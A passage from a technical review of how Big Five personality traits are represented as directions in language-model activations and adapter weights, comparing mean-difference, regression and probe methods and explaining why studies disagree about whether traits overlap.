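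PERSONA contrasts opposites, as the example for "consistent" shows, but the cancellation may be incomplete. The unsteered model already scores 96 for calm and 94 for dependable, so a prompt asking for either trait changes it little, while a prompt asking for nervousness or carelessness moves it far from its usual manner. Both differences would then include a shift from an unusual character to the ordinary assistant, which would make the "calm" and "dependable" directions overlap.

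This explanation gets the signs right for three of the four cosines, but I would not lean on it too heavily.

The shared step would have to be about 1.5 times as long as the trait-specific part to produce a cosine of 0.7 by itself. The unsteered model also scores 91 for compassion, so "compassionate" should overlap with "calm" and "dependable" too, but Feng and colleagues don't list that overlap among their surprises. They suggest cultural stereotypes as an explanation, which may account for some of the remaining overlap.

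*Persona Cartography* (2026) addresses the wording more directly, but it trains the model instead of steering it. It uses low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that a researcher can add to a model, scale up or down, or remove. The project covers six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using one adapter to amplify each Big Five trait and another to suppress it. Each adapter starts from a short first-person description of a character who is high or low in one trait and does not vary on the other four. Neither BIG5-CHAT's labels nor PERSONA's example prompts include that last condition.

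The adapters learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In some early versions, a larger "teacher" model wrote the preferred answer and the model in training, the "student", wrote the rejected one. Every pair therefore also contrasted the teacher's style with the student's, which would give all the adapters something in common, much like s above. When the teacher wrote both answers, the correlations between traits were lower, and amplifiers and suppressors were closer to opposite.

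The project compares two adapters by joining all the weight changes of each into one long vector and taking the cosine between the two vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every amplifier has a negative cosine with the suppressor of the same trait, but some adapters for different traits have high cosines with each other. Telling the teacher to hold the other traits constant evidently didn't remove all the overlap, and the teacher may associate one trait with another. Something in the training procedure also seems to affect every adapter. A control adapter, trained on a description that keeps all five traits fixed, still raised the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

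These cosines compare weights, and cosines between activations can be completely different. For example, the weight changes uxᵀ and uyᵀ have a cosine of zero if the inputs x and y are perpendicular, but both move the activation along the same direction u, the first in response to x and the second in response to y.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft that builds on this work, studies 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on one personality adjective. The project retrained 40 of them on the same data from a different random start. The cosine between the old and new versions of an adapter was only about 0.02, but the pattern of cosines among the adapters was almost identical (a correlation of 0.997). A small cosine between two adapters' weights therefore doesn't show that they do different things, and only the pattern is worth comparing with activations.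 The pattern among the adapters correlates at 0.70 with the pattern among vectors from prompted activations.

The draft also measures how the choice of contrast affects the cosines. In a first stage, the adapters learned from pairs in which the rejected answer came from a character with the opposite trait. Adjectives from opposite ends of the same Big Five trait then had an average cosine of −0.08. In a second stage, new adapters learned to imitate transcripts of the model in character, with no rejected answers. The average for opposites rose to +0.12, so adjectives such as "talkative" and "quiet" pointed slightly the same way on average. One direction common to all the second-stage adapters accounted for 15% of each one's squared length, which by itself adds about 0.15 to every cosine. Steering the model along that direction turned its advice to the user into first-person speech in character.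 This direction is the shared movement s from the worked example, measured in a single small model.

A similar test could be run on activations. Feng and colleagues tried prompts written by four models, and their steering score on Llama-3-8B fell only from 9.60 to 8.93 out of 10 when a model with about a billion parameters wrote the prompts instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared the scores but not the angles between the trait directions. Recomputing the cosines for each set of prompts, and for a set that tells the model to keep the other four traits fixed, would show how much of the overlap between "calm" and "dependable" comes from the wording.

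## Directions from regression and classifiers, and why methods disagree

A third way to get a direction is to fit a linear model that predicts a trait from the activations and take its weight vector, called the regression direction. Frising and Balcells fitted such models to trait scores and found little overlap between traits, while Hoppe and colleagues fitted them to high and low labels and found considerable overlap. Some of this disagreement may be purely mathematical, because regression directions and mean differences can lead to opposite conclusions about whether two traits overlap, even on the same data.

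### Regression on the scores of 406 characters

Llama 3.3 70B answered the 50 questionnaire items as a fictional character and explained each answer in a sentence or two. Frising and Balcells used these explanations as a description of the character. They told the model to respond consistently with the description and asked it ten questions, ranging from one about a difficult decision, which left room for personality, to one about the primary colours, which left almost none. At every layer, Frising and Balcells recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, their average over the prompt, and their average over the response.

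For each trait and layer they then fitted

s = w · a + b

by least squares, where s is the trait score, a is the activation, b is a constant and w is the regression direction. Before fitting, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, so that individual quirks would cancel. They report that this stabilised the fit and gave the same directions for different questions. The inner products between different traits came out low.

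But the averaging leaves very few data points. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 add up to a score between 10 and 50, so each trait's regression has at most 41 points, one per score. The activations have 8,192 entries, so a linear model has far more weights than points and can generally fit the scores perfectly even if the activations contain no information about personality. Infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and standard software returns the shortest one.

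If each character's activation were just a random deviation, unrelated to every other character's, the shortest weight vector would be roughly a sum of these deviations, each multiplied by how far the character's score is from the mean. The cosine between the extraversion and agreeableness vectors would then be close to the correlation between the two traits' scores across the characters. So noise alone could make two traits look orthogonal only if their scores were nearly uncorrelated.

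Several results suggest that the directions contain more than noise. Directions for the same trait align reasonably well across the three kinds of activation. They also separate adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, even though the regression didn't use those adjectives. In another test, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. Adding the extraversion direction computed from the prompt average steadily moved its choices from one set to the other.

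The alignment is the weakest of these three results. All the activations come from the same characters, so the many quirks in their descriptions can affect all of them. Tony Soprano's description compares his emotions to "the weather in Jersey", and ChatGPT-5 identified him from it with 95% confidence. A direction that partly reflected who the characters are would also align across positions. The adjective test is better evidence, but a vector 70 degrees away from the true direction can still sort adjectives well if its noise has little to do with the adjectives.

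### Directions of greatest variance

Frising and Balcells compared their regression directions with the directions along which the activations vary most, which they found by singular value decomposition (SVD) without using the trait scores. At the last token, the SVD directions were nearly orthogonal to the regression directions. The SVD directions also failed to steer the model, and those computed for different traits tended to align with each other. The largest variation in the activations apparently does not come from a Big Five trait. It could come from the topic, since the data included ten very different questions.

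They relate this to *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024), which they describe as positing "a single global personality direction". That description is misleading, because Allbert and colleagues computed a separate vector for each of 179 traits. For each trait, they took the average activation at layer 18 of Llama 3 8B under a system prompt such as "You are deeply introverted" and subtracted the average under neutral prompts. Because these mean differences use neutral prompts as the baseline, any shift in activations common to all characters stays in every vector.

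Allbert and colleagues then sorted the 179 vectors into 20 clusters, some of which combine different Big Five traits. "Anxious" is in a cluster with "shy" and "humble", and "calm" is in one with "patient", "forgiving" and "nurturing". Their first principal component runs from "neglectful" and "uninterested" to "planner" and "strategic thinker", and their second from "amiable" and "outgoing" to "loner" and "unsympathetic".

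*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar structure for 385 traits, with vectors computed from contrasting descriptions of behaviour. The first two principal components explain 59% of the variance, and the study matches them to a social axis and an intellectual axis that a 1968 study found in people's judgements of trait words. This is hard to reconcile with traits being orthogonal in general. If five vectors of length 1 are orthogonal, their projections onto any one plane have a total squared length of at most 2, which is an average of 40% of each vector's squared length. Five vectors with 59% each in the same plane could not all be orthogonal. The Big Five may not be typical of the 385 traits, though, since a list that long contains many near-synonyms.

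### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Hoppe and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers, called probes, on the BIG5-CHAT dialogues. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and converts it into a probability that the text is high in the trait. For each trait, they used about 10,000 texts, half high and half low, with 80% for training and the rest for validation. They trained a probe at every layer, kept the best one for each trait, and scaled its weight vector to length 1 for steering.

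In Llama-3-8B, the five independently trained probes overlap, most visibly for extraversion and openness. Hoppe and colleagues call this "intrinsic entanglement" and take it to mean that the traits are not naturally orthogonal in language models. They report similar overlap in Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, where a training method they designed to reduce it also lowered the cosines substantially.

The probes may come from different layers. A diagram on Hoppe and colleagues' conference poster shows the five traits acting at layers 1, 12, 15, 20 and 23. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that researchers often reuse one layer's direction in another because both residual streams have the same number of entries, although the same vector may not have the same meaning in both. If the probes do come from different layers, their cosines could understate the overlap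 within one layer, as could the cosines between Bhandari and colleagues' weighted sums.

The probes differ from Frising and Balcells' regressions mainly in the data they are fitted to. Both methods learn weights that predict a trait, so if regression always produced orthogonal directions, the probes' directions should be orthogonal too.

### Weights that read a trait and vectors that move it

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). But the signal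 appears only in the first channel, so a change in the signal moves the recording along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the weight vector.

A regression direction is like (1, −1) because it is fitted to predict the trait and cancel interference. A mean difference is more like (1, 0), the direction in which the activations differ. In their second example, Haufe and colleagues show that the best classifier can put twice as much weight on a channel with no information as on the channel with the signal.

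The two kinds of vector have a simple relationship. If d is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of entries varies together, then

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, proves that logistic regression finds this direction when it has unlimited data and both classes have the same covariance. Multiplying w by Σ recovers d. w and d point in the same direction if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but activations in language models are far from meeting these conditions.

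The gap can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a state from the model's written reasoning contains enough to recover the right answer. Multiplying each probe's weights by the covariance gave almost exactly the mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights themselves had a median cosine with this vector of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. If two estimates of one property can be that far apart, the angles between properties can easily depend on which estimate is used.

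Changing the units of the activations also affects mean differences and probe weights in opposite ways. If we multiply one entry of every activation by 10, the same entry of a mean difference grows tenfold, while a probe's weight on it must shrink tenfold to give the same prediction. For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats probe weights and steering displacements as different kinds of object, even though they are stored in the same format.

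For steering, the mean difference is usually the safer choice. *The Geometry of Truth* added mean-difference and logistic-regression directions to LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. When the directions came from a set of statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, where 0 is no effect and 1 is full success, although the two methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

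### A model with two traits

A small model shows how these differences affect the angle between traits. Suppose an activation depends on two trait scores:

a = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + noise

The scores s₁ and s₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The encoding directions u₁ and u₂ have length 1, and the cosine between them is c. Whether the directions are orthogonal is most naturally a question about c, but neither standard method always measures c.

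Take the mean difference first. Texts that are one unit higher in the first trait are, on average, r units higher in the second. The mean differences therefore point along

d₁ ∝ u₁ + r u₂ and d₂ ∝ r u₁ + u₂

and the cosine between them is

cos(d₁, d₂) = (2r + (1 + r²)c) / (1 + r² + 2rc)

If the encoding directions are orthogonal, the cosine becomes 2r/(1 + r²). A correlation of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.69, as in the earlier example of text with 0.4 units of spillover. If the scores are uncorrelated, the cosine is c, so the mean difference gives the correct value.

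When there is very little noise, regression instead gives a predictor of s₁ that responds to the first trait and not the second, so w₁ · u₁ = 1 and w₁ · u₂ = 0. The shortest vector that meets both conditions points along u₁ − c u₂, and the one for the second trait points along u₂ − c u₁. The cosine between these is −c, whatever the value of r. If the encoding directions are orthogonal, regression therefore recovers them and gives a cosine of zero, even when the scores are strongly correlated. If the encoding directions overlap, each weight vector tilts away from the other trait's direction, which cancels that trait's effect but gives the cosine the wrong sign.

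Noise changes this because ignoring the other trait completely leaves less signal to predict from, which makes predictions less accurate when noise is high. The best predictor is then partly influenced by the other trait, and with very heavy noise it becomes the mean difference. The penalty on large weights that Hoppe and colleagues used has a similar effect. The table gives the cosines for three cases, with the noise variance in each direction measured relative to the variance of one trait's score.

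| | Mean difference | Regression, no noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1 | Noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4, c = 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| r = 0, c = 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| r = 0.4, c = 0.4 | 0.85 | −0.40 | −0.22 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

In the first row, a researcher using mean differences would report strong overlap and one using low-noise regression would report orthogonality, even though both had computed their directions correctly. In the second row, regression with moderate noise gives a cosine of 0.02 although the encoding directions are only 66 degrees apart, so a regression cosine near zero doesn't establish that c is zero.

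The directions from the two methods also steer differently. In this model, adding d₁ raises the second trait along with the first if r is positive. In the low-noise case, adding w₁ lowers the second trait if c is positive. Only u₁ changes the first trait without changing the second.

### How far the model explains the findings

In the first row of the table, cosines are high for Bhandari and colleagues' mean differences and low for Frising and Balcells' regressions, which fits the broad pattern. Hoppe and colleagues' probes seem to be an exception, since they come from regression but still overlap. This is probably because they were trained on labels instead of scores.

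A high-openness label in BIG5-CHAT records which setting the text generator used, not how much openness the text contains. If the high setting also makes the text more extraverted, then extraversion helps predict the label, and a good classifier will use it. In the earlier example with 0.4 units of spillover, the best classifier weights openness and extraversion in the ratio 1 to 0.4, provided the two traits otherwise vary independently and equally among texts with the same label. The cosine between the openness and extraversion probes is again 0.69, and more texts of the same kind would not lower it.

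To learn the difference between openness and extraversion, a probe would need training texts labeled for both traits, and texts high in openness but low in extraversion would have to be common. The fictional characters come closer to this because each has a score on all five traits. If an outgoing character is also unimaginative, the regression can learn that a high extraversion score doesn't require signs of openness.

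Averaging the characters by score removes much of this information. Among characters with the same extraversion score, differences in openness mostly cancel. Each score has about ten characters on average, so only about a tenth of the variance in openness that is independent of extraversion remains. The averaged activations therefore lie close to a line along u₁ + r u₂, which is the mean-difference direction. With enough points, regression could still use the small remaining differences, but this is much harder with 41 points in 8,192 dimensions.

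The explanation for Frising and Balcells' low overlaps depends on how strongly the characters' scores correlate. If the correlations are near zero, either noise or orthogonal encoding could produce the low overlaps. If a pair of traits correlates at around 0.4, noise would give a cosine of about 0.4, and the mean difference would give about 0.69 if the encoding directions are orthogonal. A cosine near zero would then be decent evidence that the regression had separated the two traits, though the second column of noise values in the table shows that some overlap could still be hidden. The scores are public, so the correlations are easy to check.

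The two-trait model is an explanation that fits the findings, and no study appears to have tested it. That would mean computing mean differences and regression directions from the same personality data and checking whether the cosines differ in the predicted way. The mean differences alone cannot settle the matter. Bhandari and colleagues' cosine of 0.68 between openness and extraversion is compatible with each of these combinations:

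| Correlation or spillover in the texts (r) | Cosine between encoding directions (c) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.01 |

A more direct approach is to reverse the regression and predict the activations from all five scores at once. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, as opposed to the usual decoding probe, and notes that neuroscientists already use the approach widely. In the two-trait model, its coefficients estimate u₁ and u₂, so the cosine between them estimates c whatever the value of r. It also avoids the shortage of data, because each of the 8,192 entries gets its own regression with five predictors and 406 characters, and the characters don't need to be averaged first. The scores still have to measure the traits accurately, and anything else that varies with them, such as wordiness, will still affect the coefficients.

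Research on truthfulness has produced a similar disagreement. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained logistic probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most pairs from different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, which the study describes as near-orthogonal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that plain cosines can hide real alignment between probes, because the activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 and the weights in the remaining dimensions are mostly noise. Its alternative weights each dimension by how much the data vary there:

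cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

This measure explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one kind of text worked on another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. It is the correlation between the two probes' predictions, so in the low-noise version of the two-trait model it equals r. Applied to personality, it would therefore show whether the traits occur together in the data, and it could be high even if the model encodes them along perpendicular directions.

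### Correcting for noise in the directions

Unrelated errors in two directions also shrink the cosine between them, as in the earlier example where a true cosine of 0.6 came out as 0.15. We can use split-half reliability to correct for this without knowing the true directions.

The researcher randomly divides the texts or characters into halves A and B and computes every direction twice. The cosine between the two versions of the same direction shows how reliable it is. The corrected cosine between traits 1 and 2 is then

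cos(d₁ᴬ, d₂ᴮ) / √(cos(d₁ᴬ, d₁ᴮ) × cos(d₂ᴬ, d₂ᴮ))

In that example, each estimate had a cosine of 0.5 with its true direction. If both halves give equally accurate estimates, the two estimates of each trait's direction will have a cosine of about 0.25 with each other. Dividing the measured cosine of 0.15 by 0.25 gives a corrected value of 0.6. The correction takes trait 1 from one half and trait 2 from the other, so that no character contributes to both vectors. This matters for data like Frising and Balcells', where all five regressions use the same characters and their errors are related.

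The correction is probably small for mean differences from thousands of texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* computed five versions of each direction from overlapping sets of questions. For mean differences, the least similar pair of versions had a median cosine of 0.99. For probe weights, it was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. Any two of those training sets shared about three-quarters of their questions, so versions computed from separate halves of the data would presumably agree less. Still, unreliability would have to be extreme to explain the whole disagreement. Unrelated errors could reduce a true cosine of 0.69 to 0.05 only if versions of the same direction from separate halves had a cosine of about 0.07 with each other, meaning they were almost entirely noise.

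Researchers who compare patterns of brain activity have a closely related problem. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, warn against directly comparing correlations from different brain regions, because noise and activity common to all conditions can distort them by different amounts. Their statistical model separates out both to estimate the true correlation. Correcting for split-half reliability accounts only for the noise. If high-openness texts are longer than low-openness ones, the difference will appear in both halves, and the correction will treat it as part of the trait.

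## Layer, token position and active persona

Two directions for the same trait can have a cosine as low as directions for two different traits if they come from different layers, token positions or personas. The angle between extraversion and agreeableness is therefore hard to interpret unless both directions come from the same layer, token position and persona.

### Why a direction changes with depth

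Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference between high-trait and low-trait text also builds up by addition. If d_L is the mean difference after layer L, the mean difference k layers later is

d_{L+k} = d_L + Δ_{L+1} + … + Δ_{L+k}

where each Δ is one layer's average output on the high texts minus its average output on the low texts. The original d_L stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, but it can shrink to a small part of the total. If d_L has length 1 and the later layers add differences at right angles to it until the total has length 3, the cosine between the old direction and the new one is 1/3.

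Changes of that size are common. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers 17 types of concept in 29 model architectures (493 pairs). For each pair, it compares the concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers where the model builds up the concept. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, and 91.5% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.5.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found a similar rotation in four models with 28 to 34 layers. A risk-taking direction at one layer had a cosine of about 0.5 with the same direction two layers away, but the cosine was close to chance at eight layers away. The exception was a direction named RISK-PERSONA, for which the cosine was still 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers away. If it comes from persona prompts, as its name suggests, Big Five directions from similar prompts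 may also rotate slowly across layers.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* instead treats directions at different layers as comparable, because the residual stream is additive. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the paper's vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. Cosines that high are good evidence that the vectors have something in common, but a low cosine across layers is ambiguous, because the two concepts may differ or the direction for the same concept may have changed between layers.

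One way to avoid this ambiguity is to compare the vectors' effects at a common later layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) did this with vectors trained at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning. Vectors added at layers 0 to 26 shifted the final layer's activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75, but the shifts still fell into two groups: layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. A similar comparison for the Big Five would show whether directions from different layers affect the output in the same way.

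### What mixing layers does to the cosine

The simplest remedy is to compute the cosine between two trait directions at each layer, then average the cosines. The risk-taking study recommends this order because both directions rotate together with depth, so the rotation doesn't affect the cosine within a layer. It warns that averaging each vector across layers first "destroys the relationship".

That warning is too strong when both averages weight the layers equally. Take two traits whose directions have a cosine of c at every layer, and assume that directions from different layers are orthogonal. If the first trait's sum uses weights w_L and the second's uses weights v_L, the cosine between the sums is

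cos = c × Σ w_L v_L / (√(Σ w_L²) √(Σ v_L²))

The factor after c is the cosine between the two lists of weights. It is 1 if the lists are the same. Otherwise, the sums make the traits look closer to orthogonal than they are. For example, if extraversion has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over five layers, and agreeableness has the same weights in reverse, the factor is 1/3, so a cosine of 0.6 at every layer would come out as 0.2.

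This shrinkage probably affects the cosines from Bhandari and colleagues, whose weights differ between traits. They don't publish the weights, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Their 0.68 for openness and extraversion can't have shrunk much, because c is at most 1, so the factor must be at least 0.68. Their 0.04 for conscientiousness and extraversion is much less certain, because the two directions may be nearly orthogonal at every layer or the two traits may depend on different layers. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar directions, so the shrinkage is milder than the formula implies.

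In the extreme case, each trait is taken from its own single best layer, and the two lists of weights have nothing in common unless both traits have the same best layer. Hoppe and colleagues choose layers this way and still find visible overlap, so either their chosen layers are close together or the directions stay similar across many layers. Their poster diagram places the five traits between layers 1 and 23, but it doesn't show which explanation is right because it may be only illustrative. Their search was restricted to the middle layers and could hardly have returned layer 1.

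### How the studies choose a layer

The three groups use different criteria, and only one of them measures the trait in the model's output.

Bhandari and colleagues look for the layer where a very weak trait vector changes the next token most. They add the vector at each layer while the model reads neutral prompts, and compare the next-token probabilities with and without it. Each layer's score combines two measures of how much the probabilities differ, their distance and their Kullback-Leibler divergence, with how often the most likely token changes. The highest-scoring layer becomes the trait's fixed layer. They also choose a second layer for each prompt, where steering changes the token scores most. The final method steers at both layers, with 80% of the weight on the fixed layer.

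In Llama-3-8B, combining the fixed and prompt-specific layers produced an average gap of 2.64 points between steering up and steering down, compared with 1.47 for the fixed layer alone and 0.98 for the prompt-specific layer alone. For openness and neuroticism, the prompt-specific layer had almost no effect (0.1 and 0.2 points). This is plausible because a layer can be sensitive to steering without the steering making the text more open or more neurotic. Bhandari and colleagues add the same summed vector wherever they steer, although the trait's direction may differ at that layer. The steering works well enough to suggest that, in this model, either a few layers with similar directions dominate the sum or the directions change slowly from layer to layer.

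Hoppe and colleagues choose the layer where high and low text are easiest to tell apart. They project the activations onto the probe's direction and calculate the Fisher ratio:

FR(l) = (μ_high − μ_low)² / (σ²_high + σ²_low)

Here μ_high and μ_low are the average projections of the two kinds of text at layer l, and σ² is the variance within each kind. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 1, the ratio is 4/2, or 2. The ratio stays the same when all the activations are multiplied by a constant, so it allows a fair comparison between layers whose activations differ in size. The texts for this step are sentences of fewer than 15 tokens, written by Gemini 3 Pro. An appendix gives a slightly different account, in which the choice depends on how accurately the probe classifies held-out text.

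The choice of layer mattered a great deal in their experiment, which aimed to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Steered at the selected layers | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Steered at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

With randomly chosen layers, the model stayed close to its baseline. But the Fisher ratio used to select the layer increases with any difference between the high and low texts, including spillover from another trait. It therefore doesn't show that the selected layer is where the trait is most disentangled from other features, as Hoppe and colleagues describe it. In the earlier example, the high-openness texts also exceeded the low ones by 0.4 units of extraversion. If the noise were equal in every direction, this spillover would raise the best probe's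 ratio by 16%.

Good separation doesn't guarantee good steering either. *The Steerable Self* compared several interventions on small Llama models. Adding the mean difference raised the judge's trait scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probe directions had no reliable effect, even though both methods peaked at the same layers.

Feng and colleagues measure the steered behaviour directly. They added each of their ten vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at five different layers, always with α = 1, and had the judge score the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the vectors and the average of all ten:

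| | Unsteered | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 17.5 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 21.2 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 84.4 | 63.9 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Average of all ten | 49.4 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 71.4 | 56.7 |

Steering at layer 5 has almost no effect, and layer 20 is clearly the best. "Careless" accounts for nearly half of the increase from layer 15 to layer 20, but layer 20 is still the best without it. Steering could be weaker at early layers partly because the vectors are shorter, since the same α gives a smaller push when the mean difference is small. Vector length is unlikely to explain the drop at layer 25, because activations usually grow with depth.

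Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten vectors. The other two, "calm" and "dependable", scored near the top of the scale at every layer. Using one layer for all traits therefore seems to make little difference in this model, although the sweep tested only one layer in five and could have missed small differences between traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compared similarities among 385 trait vectors with human judgements in the same model, and the match was also best at layer 20 for all three of its prompting methods. *Persona Matters* (2026), which uses personality vectors to study how models write and grade short answers, also uses one layer for every trait. A cosine matrix needs a common layer, so PERSONA's cosines are easier to interpret in this respect than those from the other two groups.

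### Overlap at different depths

No published study appears to give the five-by-five matrix for every layer. Frising and Balcells come closest. They computed regression directions at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B, but show the inner products only for layer 18 and report that other layers behave the same way.

Layer 18 is less than a quarter of the way through the model's 80 layers. The equivalent depth in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, is about layer 6, where PERSONA's vectors had hardly any effect. Frising and Balcells' own adjective test worked best in the middle to late layers. The low overlap at layer 18 would be more informative if we also had the overlap for layers 40 to 60, where the directions capture their traits better.

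Some indirect evidence suggests that the traits become more mixed in later layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) projected residual-stream activations into a low-dimensional map and measured how well the five traits formed separate clusters. The clusters were clearest in the early to middle layers and blurred in later ones, although linear probes could still identify the traits at every depth. However, the map doesn't preserve angles, and separate clusters don't require orthogonal directions. Early activations also largely reflect the words in the text, so texts about parties and texts about tidiness could form separate clusters because they use different words, regardless of personality.

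Other studies find more of the personality signal in later layers. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a base model with versions fine-tuned for particular traits and found that their activations diverged steadily with depth, especially after layer 16. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found large differences between personas, including ethical and political ones, only in the final third of the layers. If these results carry over to the Big Five directions, a matrix from an early layer could miss most of the structure that affects the output.

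A cosine matrix for every layer would show whether the choice of layer could explain conflicting results. If the cosine between openness and extraversion rose from 0.1 at layer 5 to 0.7 at layer 20, two studies could report opposite results for the same model because they read different layers. If it stayed near 0.7 at every layer, the texts and the estimator would be the remaining explanations. Researchers already have most of the data, since they usually record activations at every layer before choosing one. Each cosine would need a split-half correction at its own layer, because noisier directions in the early layers would make the traits look more orthogonal there.

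### Which tokens to average

The studies also take activations from different tokens. Bhandari and colleagues use the last token of a finished text, and Feng and colleagues average over the model's own response. Frising and Balcells compare the average over the prompt, the last prompt token and the average over the response.

The prompt average, the last prompt token and the response average could easily give different directions. The prompt average includes the character description, so it partly reflects that description's wording. The last token comes just before the answer, and the response average reflects how the model then expresses the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, a summary of the research behind PERSONA's recipe, gives some reason to expect a link between the last token and the response average. Activation along the "evil" vector was already high before the model began an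 evil response, so it predicted the persona.

In Frising and Balcells' regressions, the directions for different traits overlapped little at all three token positions, so the choice of token is unlikely to explain their result. Each trait's direction aligned reasonably well across the three positions. This wasn't guaranteed, because the directions of greatest variance at those positions were almost orthogonal to one another.

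The choice between prompt and response averages had a larger effect on steering. When the model chose between introverted and extraverted statements, the extraversion vector from the response average shifted its choices more gradually but less reliably than the vector from the prompt average. Two vectors that align reasonably well can therefore differ in how useful they are for steering.

PERSONA conflicts with Bhandari and colleagues on extraversion and emotional stability, but the two studies differ in model, text, layer and token position, so the conflict can't be attributed to any one of these. *Persona Matters* computes all three kinds of average before choosing the response average. Reporting the cosine matrix for each would isolate the effect of position with almost no extra work.

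### The persona the model is playing

Most researchers extract trait vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares these vectors with ones extracted after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially depending on the persona, and this held across traits and personas. These differences corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well probes detected the trait.

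This result means that the difference in activations between assertive and unassertive answers depends on the active persona. If a persona only shifted all the activations by a fixed amount, the shift would cancel in the subtraction.

Curvature may be one reason a trait's direction changes with the persona. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that persona representations lie on a curved surface, with positive curvature (like a sphere) for professional personas and negative curvature (like a saddle) for fictional characters. On a curved surface, following the same instruction can take you in different directions depending on where you start. For example, an arrow pointing east in Greenwich is at right angles to one pointing east in Bangladesh, a quarter of the way around the globe. Similarly, "more extraverted" could be one direction for a librarian and another for a comedian.

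Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues found a more stable direction in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks the model would choose, and a single preference vector tracked the model's choices as they changed across personas. This is compatible with the workshop finding, because a probe can keep working after the underlying direction has turned by 60 degrees. Half of any movement along the new direction still projects onto the old one. Preferences between tasks may also generalise better than personality traits.

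If a persona rotates all of the Big Five directions together, the angles between them stay the same and one matrix of those angles describes every persona, though the vectors themselves need recomputing. If each direction rotates separately, extraversion and agreeableness could be orthogonal in the default assistant but overlap in a simulated patient. A matrix computed from the assistant would then be a poor guide to combining several trait vectors on top of a persona prompt.

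Frising and Balcells' regressions average over this variation because they fit each direction to all 406 characters at once. A researcher could run a first test on their data by splitting the characters into two groups, such as those high and low in agreeableness, estimating the encoding directions for the other four traits in each group, and comparing the two sets of cosines. Repeating this with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the cosines differ by chance.

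## How the Big Five correlate in people

People's questionnaire scores on the Big Five are correlated, with most correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 when each trait is scored so that higher is more desirable. Psychologists disagree more about the cause of these correlations than about their size. The traits themselves may be correlated, people may rate themselves too favorably on all of them, or questions meant to measure one trait may also measure another.

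### Rotation and the reputation for independence

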